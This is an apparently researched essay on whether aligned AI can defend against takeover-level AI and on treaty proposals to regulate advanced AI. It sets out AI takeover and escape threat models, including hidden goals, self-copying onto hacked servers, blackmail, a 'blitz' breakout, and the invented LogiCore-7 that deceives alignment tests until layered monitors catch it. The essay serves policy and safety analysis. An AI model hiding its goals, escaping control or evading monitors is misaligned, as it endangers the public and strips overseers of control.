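Kokotajlo and Buterin were arguing about a harder case than Barten's. In *AI 2027*, the strongest AI in the world is misaligned and the defenders have to catch up, whereas in Barten's 2023 argument the aligned AI comes first. Kokotajlo wrote that it may be acceptable for weaker AIs to be misaligned as long as the most powerful ones are not. But both he and Buterin see defense as an addition to regulation. Kokotajlo thinks offense generally beats defense in AI and wants international control of AGI development. Buterin wants to slow superintelligence down, preferably with a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

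### Barten and Martin's analysis

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (July 2025), Barten and Sammy Martin return to the question of whether aligned AI could stop takeover-level AI, meaning AI capable enough to take over the world if it tried.

They describe two kinds of attack. In a post-deployment takeover, an AI makes itself indispensable to the economy and perhaps the military, hides its real goal, gains control of factories or robots, and strikes when it is ready. In a pre-deployment "blitz", a less capable AI breaks out during or soon after development and uses whatever is within reach, such as vulnerable power grids, known pathogens and people it can blackmail. It might try this even if its chances were poor, because its developers were about to replace it or because it overestimated itself. Defenders would face a weaker AI in a blitz than in a post-deployment takeover,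 but they would have less time to notice the threat and could rely only on defenses that already exist.

Barten and Martin then point out a handicap that Barak and Buterin hardly consider. An aligned AI answers to people, and those people have to obey the law. An unaligned AI can copy itself onto hacked servers, hire helpers with stolen money and manipulate anyone it likes. The defender may have more money, staff, credibility and help from the authorities, so the handicap need not be decisive. What the defender may do depends on its legal form, and they consider five:

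- An AI security company can protect its clients' systems but has few legal options outside them.
- An AI police force has wider powers, but only within its own state and only once an AI has broken the law.
- An AI army can act abroad, at the risk of starting a war, but typically not against its own state's citizens.
- An AI security service can act secretly at home or abroad, possibly outside local law, and may cause an escalation if someone finds out.
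- An AI sovereign takes over the functions of a state, as a close adviser to its leader, and can do anything the constitution allows.

The sovereign has the most freedom to act, but putting an AI in that position comes uncomfortably close to the outcome the defense is meant to prevent.

The hardest legal case is an AI whose owner does not want anyone to stop it. The owner may think an AI would run the world better, or may not believe it is dangerous. Police would have to wait for a crime, and an AI that gained power through lawful persuasion might never commit one. Legislators could give defensive AIs more freedom, but that freedom might threaten citizens, and Barten and Martin doubt that such laws would pass unless the public understood the risk. They note that governments with enough political support can already block a dangerous project before deployment. Without that support, an aligned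 AI could not legally block it either. Aligned AI might still make the world harder to take over once a dangerous AI is loose.

Barten and Martin also estimate who has the advantage in six areas, and call these estimates speculative.

| Area | Advantage today | What AI could do for the attacker | What AI could do for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly with the attacker | Create new pathogens quickly | Detect outbreaks and make countermeasures locally |
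| Cybersecurity | Moderately with the attacker | Find and exploit flaws, copy itself | Prove code correct, patch it automatically |
| Information at scale | Unclear, perhaps with the attacker | Produce mass propaganda | Verify claims and expose manipulation |
| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | Tailor arguments to psychological weaknesses | Advise people and warn them of manipulation |
| Physical defense | Depends on the context | Improve drones, invent new weapons | Improve surveillance, harden infrastructure |
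| Economic niches | Uncertain | Earn or steal resources | Occupy the niches first |

They don't find a clear advantage for the defender in any of the six. They hope for a "Swiss cheese" defense, in which several imperfect layers cover each other's gaps.

They illustrate it with LogiCore-7, an imaginary AI from a large technology consortium. It passes every alignment test but has a hidden goal of increasing its control over its network. After deployment, it plants extra copies of itself, describing them as protection against faults, and breaks into control systems at partner warehouses. Security monitors detect unusual encrypted traffic, and a separate system flags how much computing power LogiCore-7 uses to copy itself. AI advisers connect the two warnings, and human operators isolate the servers and patch the flaws before it can do more.

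The example shows how a second layer can catch what the first one missed. But Barten and Martin have written it so that the AI leaves traces and the monitors work. Nobody in the consortium resists the shutdown, so the example also avoids the legal problem they raised. A fairer test would include an AI that knows what the monitors look for and an owner who thinks the alarm is false.

### The single domain theorem

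Barten and Martin argue that any layered defense fails if offense can win in just one domain that is sufficient for takeover. They call this the "single domain theorem." It is true almost by definition, since winning in such a domain is assumed to be enough for takeover. The threat to layered defense therefore depends on whether any such domain exists.

They think the ability to make an incredibly deadly bioweapon plausibly qualifies. But an AI that still needed humans to run its power stations and chip factories would be killing the people it depended on, so to take control it would also need robots and some way to deal with survivors. A bioweapon alone may therefore not be enough for takeover, but it may be enough to kill everyone, which would be an existential catastrophe even if the AI then stopped working.

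Their other example is an AI that escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. This takes hacking, persuasion and control of a weapon, and defenders can interrupt it at each step. The example better illustrates why layers of defense help than how a single domain could be enough.

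Buterin had earlier told an interviewer that strong defense in one domain can make up for weak defense in another, as has often happened in the history of war. A reader wondered how good cybersecurity could make up for a bioweapon. It can only do so if the attacker has no way to get one without hacking a laboratory. If an attacker has an even chance in each of three domains, independently of the others, it succeeds 12.5 percent of the time when it has to win in all three and 87.5 percent of the time when any one is enough.

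Barten and Martin conclude that the offense-defense balance "remains uncertain", so humanity may still face an existential threat after someone solves alignment. This is a change from 2023, when Barten thought offense would probably win. On LessWrong, he has also listed the balance among his main unresolved questions. This uncertainty extends to his ranking of regulation above alignment, because in the illustrative comparison of the two routes, alignment did better once defense had a little more than a one in three chance of succeeding.

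### Evidence from 2026

Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so they give some idea of how quickly advanced AI reaches people whom nobody supervises. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long they took to match earlier scores of the best proprietary models. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The research organization Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla (2026), in *The State of Open Source AI*, estimated about 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The true gap may be wider, since an earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

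If these lags persist, a lab that aligned the first takeover-level AI would have only a few months before others could download something similar. That supports Barten's premise that safe AIs do not stop other people from building dangerous ones. In Kokotajlo's scenario, where the leader is misaligned, a short lag helps if one of the followers is aligned. But benchmark scores leave out computing power, which matters most in Barak's argument. A small group could download a model but lack the data center to run millions of copies. The lag could also change completely once AI starts to improve itself.

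The evidence on cyberattacks is more worrying. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges on real software and hardware, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 percent. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. In another test by Irregular, the average success rate rose from 27 percent for Sol to 59 percent for Astra.

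Other models have made similar gains. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's multi-step attack simulations. The institute took the results as a sign that recent progress went beyond a single model family. But none of these scores show who would win if an equally capable AI were defending, which is the question in dispute. Controlling the world would also take much more than breaking into one system.

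The defender's success depends heavily on whether AI can prove large amounts of code correct, which Barten and Martin list among the main uncertainties in cybersecurity. Even then, a proof covers only the property somebody chose to prove, and it gives no protection against a stolen password or an employee whom an AI has persuaded to help. Fixes also have to reach users. An October 2026 report on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes how the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, after the fixes had become public but before users received them. Even if an aligned AI finds every flaw first, attackers can still exploit those flaws if people are slow to install its fixes.

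Tests of hacking are weak evidence about biology, where Barten and Martin think the attacker's advantage is greatest. Software developers can send a fix around the world in hours, but the filters, lamps and sensors in Buterin's plan have to be installed in buildings.

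## Regulation first or alignment first, 2024 to 2026

In 2023, Barten called for a global, indefinite limit on advanced AI. He presented a more concrete proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in TIME in November 2024. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) added the details in *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Countries that sign the treaty, which must include at least the United States and China, promise to halt any potentially unsafe AI training within their borders once AI comes too close to escaping human control. Training continues until then. Barten contrasts this with the immediate global pause that PauseAI wants, which many people find politically unacceptable because AGI may still be far off. He still wants the rules in place early because another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, might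 put AGI only a few months of training away.

AI Safety Institutes, public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would judge the risk. They would set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model and revise it over time. They would test each model above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings, while accredited private auditors examined the developer's security and safety culture. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military projects. Unlike several rival proposals, it has no exemption for an international research lab.

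To check compliance, governments would track chips through customs and financial records and look for data centers in satellite images and energy data. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computation those customers use. Inspectors could visit routinely or, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, demand a visit when a state suspects a violation. Scholefield and colleagues rate customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible of these methods and tracking devices built into chips as the least feasible, because the devices still need research.

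The treaty's trigger for a pause is its weakest part. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that testing is an immature science. Rewording a prompt can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm. The treaty is also unclear about what happens when the tests are inconclusive. A developer should convince the institutes that the risk is acceptable, but a pause is required only if the institutes determine that it is not. Many models would probably fall in between. Pausing all of them would come close to Barten's 2023 ban, but if all of them were allowed through, the treaty might never stop anything.

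Relying on safety institutes as judges also poses a problem. The TIME article lists China among the countries with a safety institute, but the 2025 paper says that China has no official one and that five Chinese institutions share the work. Each institute may be able to look inside only its own country's models. Washington would then have to trust Chinese tests of Chinese models, and Beijing would have to trust American tests of American models.

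In TIME, Barten suggests that labs might still develop more general AI if they can show that the risk of losing control is below, for example, 0.002 percent per year, a figure he takes from nuclear reactors. If 50 systems each carried that risk independently, the total would be about 0.1 percent a year, or a little under 10 percent over a century. The figure looks too generous for AI, because a reactor accident does not kill everyone. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI takeover with anything close to this precision.

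The treaty is much milder than the limit Barten called for in 2023. It lets developers continue until the institutes object, and resume if they can prove their model is safe. Alignment research would help them prove this. In a reply under *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (2025), Barten also named a route that the 2023 post didn't mention, "mutually assured AI malfunction", in which rival states deter one another from dangerous projects by threatening sabotage.

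### Yudkowsky's case for law

Yudkowsky, whose "burn all GPUs" became the stock example of a pivotal act, had called for an international shutdown before Barten's post. In March 2023 he wrote in TIME that governments should impose an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs and keep lowering the permitted amount of computation as algorithms improved. He said governments should be willing to launch an airstrike to destroy a large cluster of chips built by a country outside the agreement. He thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years.

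Yudkowsky (2026) returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He argues that such attacks could not save anyone, even if they were morally permissible. If one company closed, others would buy its chips, and a superintelligence trained in Iceland would also kill people in every other country. Stopping 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than prevent 5 percent of deaths. He concludes that the ban has to apply everywhere, and that only states can enforce it in a way that people can predict and avoid. He proposes putting the expensive chips in a limited number of data centers under international supervision.

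Yudkowsky responds to the worry that this needs a worldwide tyranny by pointing to nuclear weapons. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought that only a world dictatorship could stop them from spreading, but governments slowed the spread without one. This fairly answers the claim that control always requires tyranny. But the nuclear powers kept their arsenals, and a few more countries built their own. Humanity survived that, but Yudkowsky thinks it would not survive a single superintelligence.

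Yudkowsky and Barten support similar policies for different reasons. Yudkowsky wants a ban because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Barten's distinctive claim is that the world would need strict regulation even if somebody knew how. A person can accept everything in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* and still think alignment would end the danger.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

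Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written a draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose a coalition led by the United States and China, the first two members of its governing council. Its main terms are:

- No one may train a model with more than 10^24 computational operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
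- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments locate existing AI chips, track new ones and check what their owners use them for.
- Research that would bring superintelligence closer, or make the agreement harder to verify, is illegal. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars stay legal.
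- Enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to other ways of disrupting a project.

The upper limit is below the amount of computation used to train some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, but not train new ones on that scale.

The ban on research is the most controversial term, but without it the computing thresholds would become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anybody could train it without approval. Governments would have to keep lowering the thresholds until they were monitoring ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues hope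 to avoid this by stopping the research, which they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do.

Scher and colleagues reject Barten's proposal for a treaty that would stop AI development only after a warning. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, and that once one has, governments must control its use as well as further training. Chips would also continue to spread before the warning, and states might build secret facilities. Their objection is strong if the first model to fail a test is already dangerous. Barten's treaty has a political advantage, because states would give up much less when they sign.

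Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They think it could also help authoritarian governments, but less than the current path would. The agreement could fail because of countries outside it or secret projects within it. Since the chips would still exist, a state that openly broke the agreement might build a superintelligence before others could stop it. Scher and colleagues think the terms would have been enough if governments had adopted them at the time of writing, but that no government had the political will to do so. They therefore propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

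The agreement is meant to be temporary. Possible conditions for lifting it include an alignment field with a years-long record of success and a consensus that its methods work. This makes the agreement much closer to the postponement Barten proposed in 2020 than to the lasting ban in his 2023 post.

### How regulation might backfire

Regulation can slow the wrong companies or countries. In the discussion of *AI regulation is unsafe*, Kokotajlo worried that rules built around safety tests would end in a "selective pause" that spared the big companies, and he cited his disillusionment about this as part of his reason for leaving OpenAI. Barten hoped that a regime with such exceptions could be extended to cover everyone. If the countries that listen most to safety advocates slow down first, they may fall behind, and a closer race with China could then make American politicians want to speed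 up.

Compliance can also displace safety work. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* gives the invented example of Alice, who works on a company's safety team. A new model has passed the standard checks but is bad at recognizing faces, and her manager wants her to fix that so the model will get through regulation. Alice thinks the model has unexplored abilities that matter much more, but her manager says compliance comes first. This could plausibly happen wherever the official tests measure the wrong thing.

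One dispute under *AI regulation is unsafe* was about how long a pause should last. Matthew Barnett, who cares a great deal about people alive today, noted that about 0.7 percent of them die each year. If AGI could prevent those deaths, a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worth it for them. Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points and bring half the benefit of a ten-year pause. If the gain from that year is exactly ten points, the other nine years would add ten more, while about 6.3 percent of people alive today would die during them. The longer pause would still be worth it, but only just, and an indefinite pause would eventually lead to more deaths than it prevented.

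This calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. People who care mainly about preventing extinction, as Barten does, will accept a much longer delay. But a treaty needs the support of voters, who may care more about their own families. Barnett, who put the chance of doom at not much above 10 percent, doubted that even a one-year delay would be worthwhile.

Richard Ngo concluded that people who put the risk at 10 percent used to be natural allies of people who put it above 80 percent, but that the first group may see the regulation the second considers sufficient as a danger in itself, since it could lead to totalitarianism. Advocates can also lose credibility by warning too early. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2023 article feared that if governments became alarmed and nothing terrible happened for a few years, nobody would listen the next time.

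Most of these objections apply better to weak or partial rules than to an agreement that binds everyone. But *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* starts from the position that a strong international ban is the goal and that light-touch rules may be easier to pass in the meantime. Someone who works on regulation will probably spend years on such rules, so they should weigh the risk of backfire when deciding whether to do this work, even if the final treaty would be excellent.

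### Where one more person should work

*Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance and outreach?* (Seehrich and Schmidt, 2025) urges LessWrong's readers to shift resources from alignment research to informing policymakers and the public, and cites MIRI, which has moved much of its own effort in that direction. Seehrich and Schmidt add that even aligned AI could gradually push people out of the economy and politics unless institutions prevent it. They also report that the campaign group ControlAI cold-mailed British legislators, got 60 meetings, and persuaded 20 of the people it met to sign a statement on extinction risk.

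A commenter disputed the premise that LessWrong neglected the subject, counting 34 percent of a sample of its AI posts as clearly relevant to governance. One of the posters went through the same list and got 12 to 15 percent. Neither figure is much help in deciding where an extra person would be useful.

Barten's belief that regulation is more likely to work does not settle that either. In the earlier illustration, regulation had a 15 percent chance of working and alignment had 6 percent. Suppose 100 more people could raise the first figure to 15.1 percent or the second to 6.3 percent. Each of them would do three times as much good in alignment, even though it would still be much less likely to succeed. Other numbers could reverse the answer, because it depends on how much the extra work changes the odds.

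The value of extra work on regulation is very hard to estimate. If Yudkowsky is right that a ban works everywhere or not at all, most of the effort accomplishes nothing until the year governments sign, when it may become decisive. ControlAI's 20 signatures show that politicians will listen, but those who sign a statement may not vote for a treaty. Extra work on alignment is worth most if the problem is moderately hard. If it is easy, developers will manage without many more researchers, and if it is nearly impossible, more researchers will not help.

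The best available count suggests that governance is less neglected than it used to be. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, compared with 300 and 100 in 2022. The ratio of technical to non-technical workers therefore fell from 3:1 to 1.2:1. McAleese derived these rough figures from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and one commenter thought the technical count might be 50 to 100 percent too low. The list of non-technical organizations omits Barten's own.

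But very few of those 500 people do what Barten recommends. The count includes the staff of the European AI Office, academic centers and think tanks. The organizations that McAleese classes as advocacy had about 80 staff in total, and PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI's advocacy side, which all want to stop superintelligence, had about 35. So Barten's 2020 argument that the work is neglected still applies to the campaign for a global limit, but hardly to AI governance as a whole.

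Personal fit may matter more than any of this. Barten thought most people couldn't contribute to technical research, which is a good reason for them to consider other work but not for a skilled alignment researcher to become a mediocre lobbyist. One LessWrong commenter thought the forum's habits of blunt, public reasoning were almost the opposite of what politics requires. Others replied that candor works well with politicians and that people can learn to talk to outsiders.

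The choice between regulation and alignment is also not a sharp one, because each kind of work depends on the other. Barten's treaty cannot trigger a pause without tests that officials trust, and building them is technical work. MIRI's agreement needs ways to tell whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one. Technical work depends on regulation when companies don't adopt the safety measures it produces. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has said he knows of about 40 measures, none of them especially hard, that would probably remove much of the danger from AI. He seems to have had roughly human-level AI in mind rather than superintelligence. He has become much more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies will bother to adopt. For those measures, a law requiring them would help more than further research.

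Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt estimated the risk of AI takeover at about 45 percent if the world continues roughly as it is and 7 percent under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. He later revised the second figure to about 19 percent. Part of the lower risk under an agreement comes from having time to apply technical safety work, so the estimate supports governance but not leaving alignment to others.

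### Public awareness and government action

Barten's 2023 bet relied on public awareness continuing to rise, and it has. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. By mid-2026, about 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Yudkowsky interprets surveys as showing that most people think superintelligence is a terrible idea.

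But people can say they dislike something in a survey without giving anything up. When pollsters ask which issues matter most, few people name AI compared with inflation, jobs and health care, although the number is rising quickly. People who do worry about AI tend to rank nearer-term harms somewhat above catastrophe. Voters would have to care more than this to support a treaty that hurts the stock market.

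Coordination between governments has gone less well. A commenter on the treaty announcement in March 2025 compared the problem to climate agreements, where the largest polluters resist the largest costs, and observed that the United States had recently become less willing to bind itself. The American measures of 2026 were national.

The export-control order that made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly a government can act. But the order barred foreigners, treating advanced AI as an advantage to keep from other countries, while a treaty with China would have to treat it as a danger to both. In the same month, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October 2026, Lawfare described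 the arrangement as a licensing system in practice, though the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. Even compulsory access before release would come too late to stop an AI that could escape during training, because the model would already exist when officials first saw it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is closer to what Barten wants. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Congress has not passed it. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

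Even the full act would bind only one country, and a later Congress could repeal it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, they expect the next competitor to take perhaps a couple of years to catch up.
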